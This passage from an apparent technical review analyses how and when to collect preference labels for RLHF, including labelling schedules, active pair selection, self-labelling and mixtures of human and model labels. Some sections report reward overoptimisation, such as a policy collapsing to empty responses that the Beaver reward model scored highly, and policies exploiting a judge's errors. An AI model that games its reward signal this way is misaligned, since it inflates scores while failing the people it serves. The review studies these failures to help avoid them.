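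One variant collected all its labels at the beginning of training and performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because the policy's behaviour changed after the labels were collected.

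The effect is probably smaller for language models. The game-playing policies started with random weights, so their early clips showed hardly any competent play. A language model already writes fluent responses before preference training begins, so its first pairs can show an annotator much more of what matters later in training.

The standard version of the method bought most of its labels early but kept buying throughout. On the robot tasks, a quarter of them compared clips from the untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the rate of labelling was proportional to

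$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}.$$

Once $T$ is large, each doubling of the training time adds roughly the same number of new labels. Christiano and colleagues chose this schedule so that the judge would be good from the start and could still adapt to new behaviour. They did not compare it with an even schedule at the same budget. On the Atari games, they trained the judge only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence.

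There is also an argument for waiting before collecting labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for learning robot control from a limited number of simulated preferences. One of the algorithms tested on it, PEBBLE, first trains the robot without labels to reach as many different states as possible, because a robot that moves at random produces clips too similar for an annotator to compare usefully. PEBBLE also rescores all the robot's past experience whenever the judge changes, so the policy doesn't keep learning from outdated scores. Language-model developers can do the same with stored responses, because rescoring them needs no new gold labels.

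### Four rounds with a language model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds on a 410-million-parameter language model. The annotator was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and most of the judges had 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the annotator labelled them. A new judge then trained on the labels, and a policy trained against that judge for 6,000 PPO steps. Most results are averages over eight runs.

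The gold score improved from round to round, and the gap between it and the judge's score narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at KL divergences that large, as long as policy training restarted from the original model each round.

These results do not establish that several rounds are better than one for the same money, because Wolf and colleagues did not test a judge trained on 4,000 labels collected at the start. The developer has bought 1,000 labels by the end of the first round and 4,000 by the end of the fourth. The best results came from training each judge on all the labels so far, so part of the improvement must come from having more labels. The first judge also had only half as many labels as the floor that Gao and colleagues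 found. If a similar floor applies here, another 1,000 labels on the original policy's responses might also have helped a good deal.

Two of their variants partly separate the effect of when labels are collected from the effect of how many there are. One trained each judge only on the latest 1,000 labels, and the other on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data. Both did clearly better in the fourth round than in the first, particularly at large KL divergences. The later judges had no more training data than the first, and the policy started from the same place, so the improvement likely came from labels on more relevant responses. This is good evidence that on-policy labels are valuable, although the developer still had to buy the earlier labels to train the policies that wrote the later responses.

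The advantage of pooling all the labels was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200, which the policy could reach because the penalty on divergence was very weak (0.0001). A developer who stops training at a much lower divergence may gain less from pooling.

The starting point for each round of policy training also matters. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already overoptimised usually did not recover, even with a new judge. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final parameters gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Fresh labels are therefore more useful before a policy has overoptimised than after. This matters particularly for continuous collection,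 where training normally never restarts.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the judges from different rounds. Averaging their scores or parameters did about as well as using the latest judge alone. With judges of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the labels. Pooling is simpler, though, and old labels cost nothing to reuse.

Some overoptimisation remained even after four rounds. The judge's and annotator's average scores were close, but the full distributions of their scores diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point.

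### Continuous collection

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compared all three kinds of schedule. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored the two responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew the label at random with that probability.

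The team used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and collected one preference label for each, in batches of 64. They used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 more for the final test. The reported win rate is the annotator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

They compared four methods, which differ in more than their schedules:

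| Method | Labelled responses come from | Judge | Pairs used to train the policy, per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Trained once, then fixed | 1, chosen at random |
| Periodic | A new policy every 25,600 labels | Retrained from the start on all labels so far | 1, chosen at random |
| Online | The current policy | Updated after every 64 labels | 4, of which 3 have extreme scores |
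| Online, with uncertainty-guided queries | The current policy | As online, with an added measure of uncertainty | 4, of which 3 have extreme scores |

The periodic method retrains the judge and the policy every 400 batches. Shorter periods generally improve results but soon require too much computing. Retraining from scratch after every batch of 64 labels, up to 200,000 labels, would take about 1,560 times as much training as training once on all 200,000. The online method avoids this by adjusting the existing judge and policy a little after each batch.

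#### One online update

Each online update has four steps.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. The annotator compares two of them, chosen at random.
2. The judge learns from the 64 new labels.
3. For each prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest judge scores.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 more prompts, which get no gold labels. It trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each, and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

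This makes four pairs for every gold label. The judge's estimate determines the update for all four, including the labelled pair, so the silver-to-gold ratio is 4 to 1, or 3 to 1 if the labelled pair isn't counted. Both are well below the 13 to 32 silver labels that D2PO used for each gold label bought during training.

The policy trains on each pair in both orders. For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the strength of the update is

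$$p(Y\succ Y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator prefers $Y$. A positive value makes $Y$ more probable and a negative value makes it less probable. The small positive number $\epsilon$ is what the team calls an affirmative nudge. If $p$ is 0.7, the two responses get updates of +0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a value chosen here only as an illustration, the updates become +0.25 and −0.15.

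Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but gave a weaker policy. The nudge prevented the collapse without weakening the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* does not explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that making a response less probable does not determine which others become more probable, and some of these may be nonsense that the judge has never seen. The nudge slightly favours responses that the policy has written, which are usually sensible.

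The update also includes a KL penalty relative to a reference model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's recent ones. This prevents sudden changes but lets the policy move far from its starting point over time. Continuous training therefore depends on the judge staying accurate as the policy changes.

#### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The fourth method chooses which two of the 16 responses to send to the annotator. To do this, the team added an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks to the judge, increasing the judge's size by less than 5 per cent. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the labels. The networks tend to give similar scores to responses like those already labelled, but their random parts make their scores differ on unfamiliar ones.

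Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that the annotator will prefer the first response, and the method selects the pair on which these predictions vary most. In an example about classifying a comment's sentiment, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

This rule differs from the one in D2PO, which chose pairs with nearly equal scores. If all 100 networks predict a 50 per cent chance, the responses are probably equally good, and a label would be close to random. If half the networks predict 20 per cent and half predict 80 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but a label helps to show which half is right.

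The benefit may not generalize. Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule with only three networks and found that it worsened results on some tasks. An experiment with a language model as the gold source also gave a negative result for active selection.

### The tenfold gain

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided method did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training on 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold. The researchers put the gains in earlier work on active exploration, which used a narrower range of prompts, at twofold to fivefold.

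The tenfold gain was measured, but continuous collection cannot account for all of it. The winning method also chose more informative pairs for the annotator and trained the policy on four pairs per label, while offline training used one. Three of those four had extreme scores, which usually give a clearer signal than random pairs. The team tuned each method separately, so they may have found that such changes did not help offline training, but they report no offline run with the extra pairs.

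The tenfold figure also does not show that continuous collection beats a few rounds. The periodic method first collects labels from a new policy after using 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it is still identical to offline training, while the online methods have already updated the judge more than 300 times. A fairer test of rounds at this budget would have used, say, four rounds of 5,000 labels.

The comparison favours offline training in one respect, because the reported label totals exclude the annotator judgments used to choose which version of the policy to keep. The offline method saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on the 1,000 tuning prompts. For a run with 200,000 labels, this required about 20,000 extra judgments, as many as the winning method needed as training labels. A developer using human annotators would have to pay for these judgments.

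### The thousandfold projection

The abstract of *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also projects that a million labels would match a billion labels in offline training, a thousandfold gain. This figure is an extrapolation. The team fitted the same type of curve to the win rates of each method:

$$w(n)=1-\frac12\left(\frac na\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50 per cent at $n=a$ and approaches 100 per cent as $n$ grows. A larger $b$ means a faster approach.

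To find the equivalent number of offline labels, $N$, set the two win rates equal. With subscript 1 for the uncertainty-guided method and 0 for offline training,

$$N=a_0\left(\frac n{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}.$$

The projection therefore depends heavily on the ratio $b_1/b_0$. The text gives no values for these constants, but the two reported comparisons (20,000 labels matching 200,000, and a million matching a billion) imply a ratio of about 2.2. With the same measured tenfold gain as the starting point, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500. A modest error in the fitted curves could change the projected gain several-fold.

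The curve's upper limit is also doubtful. If the starting policy already gives the best possible answer to a prompt, training cannot raise the win rate on that prompt above 50 per cent. Even where better answers exist, an answer needs a reward advantage of about 4.6 units to have a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, and that may not be achievable on most prompts.

A billion labels is also 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run used. Aouad and colleagues found that, with one-round collection, the gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. By that rule, going from 200,000 labels to a billion would increase the gain by only about 30 per cent. If offline training improves this slowly, a very large ratio may mainly reflect how little offline training gains from more labels. The measured tenfold gain is much more useful for planning a budget.

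### What a simulated annotator leaves out

A simulated annotator answers immediately. The online method needs 64 new labels before each update, so reaching 20,000 labels takes about 310 batches. If human labels arrived in weekly deliveries, as Lambert describes, those batches would take about six years. For continuous collection, human annotators would have to be available throughout training and return each batch within minutes or hours.

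Christiano and colleagues tested their method with both simulated labels and labels from human contractors, which provides some early evidence of how the two differ. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels often worked only about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest that the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and labelled at an uneven pace, which concentrated labels on a narrow part of the policy's behaviour. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. The human results are single runs, so they show only roughly how much less effective human labels were than simulated ones.

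People sometimes gave better results than simulated annotators, as on a robot task where the people were asked to favour an upright posture, and on a driving game where they rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. These preferences were more helpful than the official scores to a policy that was still learning.

Simulations can include some human failings. Lee and colleagues built annotators that flip 10 per cent of their labels, choose almost at random between similar clips, or give too much weight to the end of a clip. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour. The algorithms they tested often did poorly with flipped or noisy labels. Ties and skipped pairs did much less harm, and on a difficult walking task the annotators that used them gave better results than one that always picked the better clip. It may therefore be better to let people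 decline a comparison than to force a choice.

These simulated annotators don't get tired, and they don't represent groups of people who consistently want different things. If annotators did differ in this way, collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of how they split.

The same model usually labels the training pairs and grades the final policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used its simulated annotator to provide the labels, guide the tuning and determine the final win rates. If the annotator wrongly favours some responses, such as those in a particular style, a policy that learns the same bias gets a higher score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture overoptimisation caused by differences between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, which could make a simulated annotator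 easier to imitate than a person.

Measuring the win rate with the simulated annotator could exaggerate the advantage of continuous collection. The annotator is itself a static judge of what people prefer, trained on human comparisons of earlier responses. An efficient method may learn the annotator's errors as quickly as its sound judgments, and both would raise the win rate. Having people compare the final policies would test for this, and would take far fewer human labels than repeating the training with them.

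## Experiments with a language model as the gold source: which pairs to pay for

Labels from a strong language model cost money, unlike those from a simulated annotator, so researchers who use them have a real budget. The model may also give a different label when it judges the same pair again. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90 per cent of the pairs, while GPT-3.5 did so for only about 60 per cent, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers therefore paid for GPT-4.

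### One batch of judgments

The simplest plan is to buy one batch of gold labels, train a judge on them and use it to label the remaining pairs. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023.

1. The policy trains on the better part of about 3,000 human-written answers.
2. It writes four responses to each of up to 16,800 new prompts.
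3. A GPT model scores 1,700 of these responses from 0 to 5 and explains each score. These are the gold labels.
4. A separate copy of Llama 2 7B learns to write such explanations and scores, and becomes the judge.
5. The judge scores the other responses. The best and worst response to each prompt form a pair.
6. The policy trains on about 15,000 of these pairs by DPO.

This gives about nine silver-labelled pairs for each gold judgment. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.18 points, from only 3.15 per cent. Its score on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, rose by 1.00 point from 43.11. When the policy was trained directly on the same gold judgments, without a learned judge, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

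Much of that difference may come from the number of pairs. Each judgment scored one response, so 1,700 judgments can label at most 850 separate pairs. Chen and colleagues show that training a judge is a better use of a small budget than training the policy on so few pairs, but they don't show that the judge's labels are nearly as good as GPT's.

Each result is an average over nine runs, with three runs of DPO from each of three versions of the starting policy. The standard deviation of the AlpacaEval gain was about 0.6 points, so the gain is probably real, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods may be due to chance.

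As the budget grew, the AlpacaEval gain rose from 0.61 points with 400 judgments to 1.42 with 1,200, then fell to 1.18 with 1,700 and 0.86 with 4,800, although the judge's accuracy on held-back judgments kept rising. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's noise protects the policy from overoptimisation. But the decline is small enough to be chance, and the MMLU gain with five examples kept growing, to 1.20 points.

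They also tested whether the gold judgments should be on the policy's own responses, by having GPT score the 3,000 human-written seed answers instead. Most of these answers got high scores, so only 200 were left for training the judge after the scores were balanced. The resulting policy gained 0.84 points on AlpacaEval and 0.02 on MMLU with five examples, both less than with on-policy judgments. On MMLU without examples it gained 0.66 points, more than the 0.10 gained with on-policy judgments.

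The on-policy judge had about 1,500 training examples, so the two judges differed in the amount of training data as well as its source. In a fairer comparison, both judges had 200 examples and the policies were tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When the policies answered without writing out their reasoning, the one trained with the seed-data judge lost 5.71 points and the one trained with the on-policy judge gained 1.27. With written reasoning, both changed by less than 0.2 points. On-policy judgments therefore seem safer, though the advantage varies a lot between benchmarks.

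### No gold labels after the seed set

A developer could also stop buying labels after the first batch and let the policy judge its own responses, as in self-rewarding language models. Chen and colleagues note that the original 2024 work used Llama 2 70B, a much stronger model than theirs, and that its success depended on that strength.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, got the method to work with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They started with 2,000 gold labels from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, although the paper describes the labels as human. They trained the policy on the gold labels with DPO, then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the policy generated two responses to every prompt, ranked them by its implicit reward and was trained on the ranked pairs. The silver-to-gold ratio was 29 to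 1.

The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.58 per cent at the start, 9.03 after DPO on the gold labels, 11.88 after one self-labelled round and 16.23 after two. It fell to 15.39 after the third round, which used more than half of all the silver labels. The unadjusted win rate kept rising, from 19.94 to 21.13 per cent, but the policy's responses had also grown, from 901 characters at the start to 2,749 after the second round. On MT-Bench, mathematics scores fell and coding scores barely changed.

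Stronger starting models gained less. For Llama 3 8B, self-labelling raised the unadjusted win rate by more than nine points over DPO on the gold labels, but it raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 0.86 points. For the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, the length-adjusted gain was 1.07 points.

The initial number of gold labels still mattered after self-labelling. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for the Mistral model, and the last column shows them after two self-labelled rounds (28,000 silver labels).

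| Gold labels | DPO on gold labels only | With self-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.85% | 10.36% |
| About 1,000 | 7.68% | 12.36% |
| 2,000 | 9.03% | 16.23% |
| 6,000 | 11.37% | 18.52% |

About 1,000 gold labels with self-labelling gave a better result than 6,000 without it. But going from 2,000 to 6,000 gold labels added about 2.3 points in both columns, so more gold labels still helped when silver labels were used.

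Kim and colleagues also report that their policy beat a similar model trained on all 60,000 gold labels, by 15.39 per cent to 11.75 per cent. That model learned from other models' responses, while their policy learned from its own. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of on-policy responses from the effect of cheaper labels. A run with gold labels for the same on-policy pairs would have done so, but they did not include one.

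Kim and colleagues' results suggest why a policy might be a better judge than a ready-made reward model. They compared the policy's own labels with those from PairRM, a static judge trained on about 500,000 pairs. The two methods gave similar results after one round, but the policy's labels gave clearly better results after the second. They attribute this to distribution shift, because the policy's implicit reward changes with its responses and PairRM does not. When both judges labelled the second round for the same policy, the length-adjusted win rate was 15.08 per cent with the policy's labels and 13.57 per cent with PairRM's. This gap of 1.5 points is about as large as the standard deviation between runs with different gold labels, so the evidence for their explanation is moderate at best.

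Self-judging failed on three of the four formula tasks of Singhal and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that a chat model has already learned a good deal about helpful answers, but its earlier training contains nothing about which 30 words a formula rewards. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with no gold labels. They took a Mistral model already tuned to follow instructions and computed its implicit reward relative to the untuned version. The instruction tuning in effect supplied the preferences, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.14 to 11.59 per cent.

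Self-play fine-tuning also needs no gold labels, because it always treats a human-written answer as better than the policy's own. Chen and colleagues found that it made their policy worse. They had only 3,000 human-written answers, whereas the original work used 50,000.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why repeated rounds can help without new information. A single self-rewarding round has a failure probability of at least order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\kappa_0$ is large for a poor starting model. Further rounds shrink the starting model's influence exponentially by rewarding the model's own high-confidence answers. The early rounds therefore make the policy more consistent but do not fit it to any outside preference. Once the policy is stable, more rounds have little left to correct. This is compatible with a stall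 after two rounds, though the theorem does not predict when one will occur.

### Rules for choosing pairs

If gold labels are worth buying throughout training, the developer must choose which pairs to label. In active selection, the developer generates more candidate pairs than the budget covers and picks those whose labels should be most useful. Selection rules use different criteria for usefulness.

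One rule selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain. It estimates the entropy of the policy's responses from $N$ samples,

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x),$$

and picks the prompts with the highest values. The sum covers every token, so the rule tends to favour prompts with long answers. It also measures uncertainty about what to write, which is different from uncertainty about which response is better. A request for a poem has many good answers.

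A margin rule selects pairs by the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. Muldrew and colleagues pick the pairs with the largest gaps, hoping to find confident mistakes. DPO gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. If the gap is 3, the weight is 0.95 when the gold label contradicts the policy and 0.05 when it agrees. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 either way. A pair with a large gap therefore has a higher average weight than a pair with no gap only if the policy ranks it wrongly more than half the time. That can happen early in training, but it should become rarer as the policy learns.

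The opposite margin rule picks pairs whose predicted outcome is close to even. D2PO does this with its judge's scores, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos do it in their simulation by maximising $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first item wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this product is the information a label provides about the reward gap. It is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when one item is predicted to win 95 per cent of the time. The names of these rules can mislead. *CoAct* (2026) uses the "preference certainty" rule of Muldrew and colleagues as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty.

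Diversity rules try to cover the range of candidates. Chen and colleagues represent each candidate as a vector and choose a set $S$ that minimises

$$\max_i\min_{j\in S}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert,$$

the distance from the worst-covered candidate to its nearest selected one. With 1,700 judgments, this raised the MMLU gain with five examples from 1.00 to between 1.26 and 1.38 points, depending on whether the vector represented the prompt alone or the response as well. On AlpacaEval it made almost no difference. Both effects are within the spread between runs.

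*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertainty with diversity. For each pair, the method computes the gradient of the reward gap, which is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to change to widen that gap. It favours pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs already labelled. The formula matches the exploration bonus of Zhang and colleagues but uses gradients in place of fixed features, so the scores change with the policy. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that criteria from classical experimental design do not suit preference data, and report better label efficiency with rules built for comparisons. The *ActiveDPO* rule is close to one of those classical criteria and does not account for how close to evenly split the preference is likely to be.

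*ActiveUltraFeedback* favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality for another reason, which is that clear contrasts are good training examples. It reports matching or beating static datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. However, this rule buys gold labels for pairs that may not need them, since a silver label would also be right on most of these pairs if the prediction is reliable.

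### Gains over random choice, and losses

Muldrew and colleagues bought GPT-4 labels in batches of 128 for two models with about 800 million parameters, and repeated each experiment with nine random seeds. After every batch, they retrained the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far. On a film-review task, the large-margin rule had a win rate of 82 per cent after 256 labels, compared with 76 per cent for random pairs. After 768 labels, the rates were 90 and 88 per cent. On summaries of Reddit posts, they were 60 and 56 per cent after 512 labels. The rule made no difference in the first batch, because the policy had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences. Choosing prompts by entropy alone rarely helped.

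*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of the two rules on newer models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The method first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margins. The baseline was random selection with the same number of labels. Training took 625 steps, and the settings imply about 10,000 labels, each used four times. The gold sources ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. The win rates below are against the starting policy, judged by the GPT-5 model that supplied the labels and averaged over three runs.

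| Gold source | Policy | Task | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | Harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% |
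| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random choice did better every time, and on general instructions the selected pairs hardly improved the policy. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of gold source, policy and task, a total that includes those with reward models.

Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random choice. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. Whether this matters depends on the price of a label. If a GPU costs \$4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle. Saving one human label at \$1 would cover that, but if a language model provides labels at one cent each, active selection would have to save about 20 per cycle to break even.

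Selection did appear to prevent some collapses. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver, a safety-oriented reward model, as the gold source, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points with random pairs and stayed level with selected ones. The standard deviation over the three runs with random pairs was 15.9 points, which is what a collapse in one of the three would produce. In one such collapse, the policy's average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70 per cent. Beaver evidently scored an empty response above most of the starting policy's answers.

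Selecting pairs did not reliably protect benchmark accuracy. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the gold source, Llama 3.2 3B kept its accuracy with random pairs but lost 9.42 points on average with selected ones. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, two of the three policies lost more than nine points under either method. Checking benchmark accuracy during training would catch a collapse more dependably, and it needs no extra gold labels.

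Lin and colleagues got a more favourable result for active selection, using policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the selection rule picked 50 for labelling. Their gradient rule gave higher average rewards than random choice on both summaries and long answers to questions. The large-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues worked well on Gemma 2B but did worse than random choice on Llama 2 7B. It helped in the first round and fell behind later, which would be expected if the policy's confident rankings become correct more often as training goes on.

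*ActiveDPO* may overstate the size of the gain, because its annotators were reward models that also graded the final policies. For the question-answering task, the annotator was the same DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, policies trained on DeBERTa's labels reached win rates above 90 per cent, but some lost more than ten points of benchmark accuracy. *ActiveDPO* does not report a benchmark check, so some of the extra reward may come from exploiting DeBERTa's errors more efficiently.

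### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from selection, while *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reported its best results with uncertainty-guided queries. But selection can account for only part of the tenfold gain, because continuous collection with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

The selection rule probably explains part of the disagreement, and this explanation has the most direct evidence. Uncertainty-guided queries pick pairs on which an ensemble of scoring networks disagrees, whereas a large margin shows only that one model is confident. Lin and colleagues kept the training method and annotator the same but changed how they chose pairs, and their results went from worse than random choice to better. Oh and colleagues also found the margin rule unreliable, but they tested no other active rule, and neither group tested ensemble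 disagreement. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation, some rules that adapt to earlier results also did worse than random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit.

Run length is a weaker explanation. The uncertainty-guided run had up to 200,000 labels, about 20 times as many as the runs of Oh and colleagues, and an ensemble may need thousands of labels before its disagreements are informative. But Muldrew and colleagues saw their largest gain after only 256 labels, so a benefit is possible even in a short run. None of these groups compared the ensemble rule with a margin rule at several run lengths.

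The candidate pool differs too. The uncertainty-guided method could choose among 120 pairs per prompt, whereas Lin and colleagues had only three pairs per prompt but could choose among 1,000 prompts. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's responses are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on, but they did not test this by varying the pool. If model strength alone removed the benefit of selecting pairs, that benefit should also have disappeared for the 9-billion-parameter policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which was larger than any of theirs.

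Differences in how the studies measured success cannot fully explain their conflicting results. Oh and colleagues reported benchmark accuracy, which most other studies of selection did not, but they also reported win rates judged by the model that supplied the labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used that measure too, yet selection still did not consistently do better in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

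The studies also differ in what the labels train. Oh and colleagues used each gold label to update the policy directly. In the uncertainty-guided method, the label first improves a separate judge, which then ranks many other responses, so a well-chosen label can affect several silver ones. But Chen and colleagues also selected labels for a judge, using diversity, and found gains too small to distinguish from chance. None of these studies tested this explanation by running the same selection rule with and without a judge on the same gold budget.

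## Experiments with human labels: how small a human share suffices

People are usually the slowest gold source and often the most expensive, so developers want them to label as small a share of the pairs as possible. To find out how small that share can be, researchers often take a dataset in which every pair has a human label and replace most of the labels with a model's. They then compare training on this mix with training on all the human labels. These experiments involve no new annotators, so they leave out delays and new disagreements.

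### Choosing which pairs go to people

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, asked which pairs gain most from a human label when a language model labels the rest. They took about 10,000 pairs that each had both a human label and a language model's, and made many random mixtures of the two. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then fit a regression to predict a mixture's accuracy from features of the pairs that get human labels, such as the complexity of the prompt. Given a new dataset, their method, HyPER, uses the regression to search for the mixture with the highest predicted accuracy.

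The chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13 per cent higher on RewardBench than human labels alone or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. Miranda and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, and there the mixtures' advantage was 2 to 3 per cent. They did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether the mixtures still work well under distribution shift. A high RewardBench score is also weak evidence of a good judge. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 did not consistently do better on newer tests than those scoring about 80.

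In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model's scores help identify pairs that the language model probably mislabelled, and people check these and correct the mistakes. The reward model then trains again on the corrected data, and the cycle repeats. On HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), *RLTHF* reports matching full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the human effort.

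Both datasets come with stored human labels. If a correction is simply the stored label, it always agrees with the standard used for full annotation, whereas a newly hired annotator would often disagree with it. The percentage also depends on the size of the dataset. Six per cent of 100,000 pairs is 6,000 labels, but 6 per cent of 10,000 is 600, well below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found for training a reward model.

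### Human labels as guidance for language models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses each human label more than once. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to work out which labels to trust. The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, each with three steps.

1. A reward model trains on the silver labels, and the human-labelled pairs show where it makes mistakes.
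2. For each human-labelled pair, a search finds similar pairs in the unchecked pool. It takes eight if the reward model ranked the pair wrongly and $\lceil 8(1-p)\rceil$ if it ranked the pair correctly, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the preferred response. At $p=0.6$ that means four new pairs, and at $p=0.95$ only one.
3. Several language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in their prompt as examples. The final label combines repeated answers from each model and then the answers of different models.

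The second stage used no new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on the human-labelled pairs alone and used it to filter tens of millions of further pairs. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs. In a spot check, people agreed with 86 per cent of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92 per cent of those they reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent.

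Human labels accounted for most of the improvement. In a single-round test, language models that filtered the data without human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Human curation added 2.3 points, and putting human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9. Over eight rounds, the score rose from 71.0 to 79.0 with human guidance and to 74.2 without it. Adding the reversed pairs raised the guided score to 83.0 but the unguided score only to 74.5, presumably because reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong.

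The benefit of human labels depended heavily on how people made them. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which could be chance because the sets of pairs in this comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points. Labels from annotators who also had search engines, language models and written guidance for each pair improved it by 3.2 points. The human labels in this project were therefore partly the work of machines, and a crowdworker's quick choice may be worth much less.

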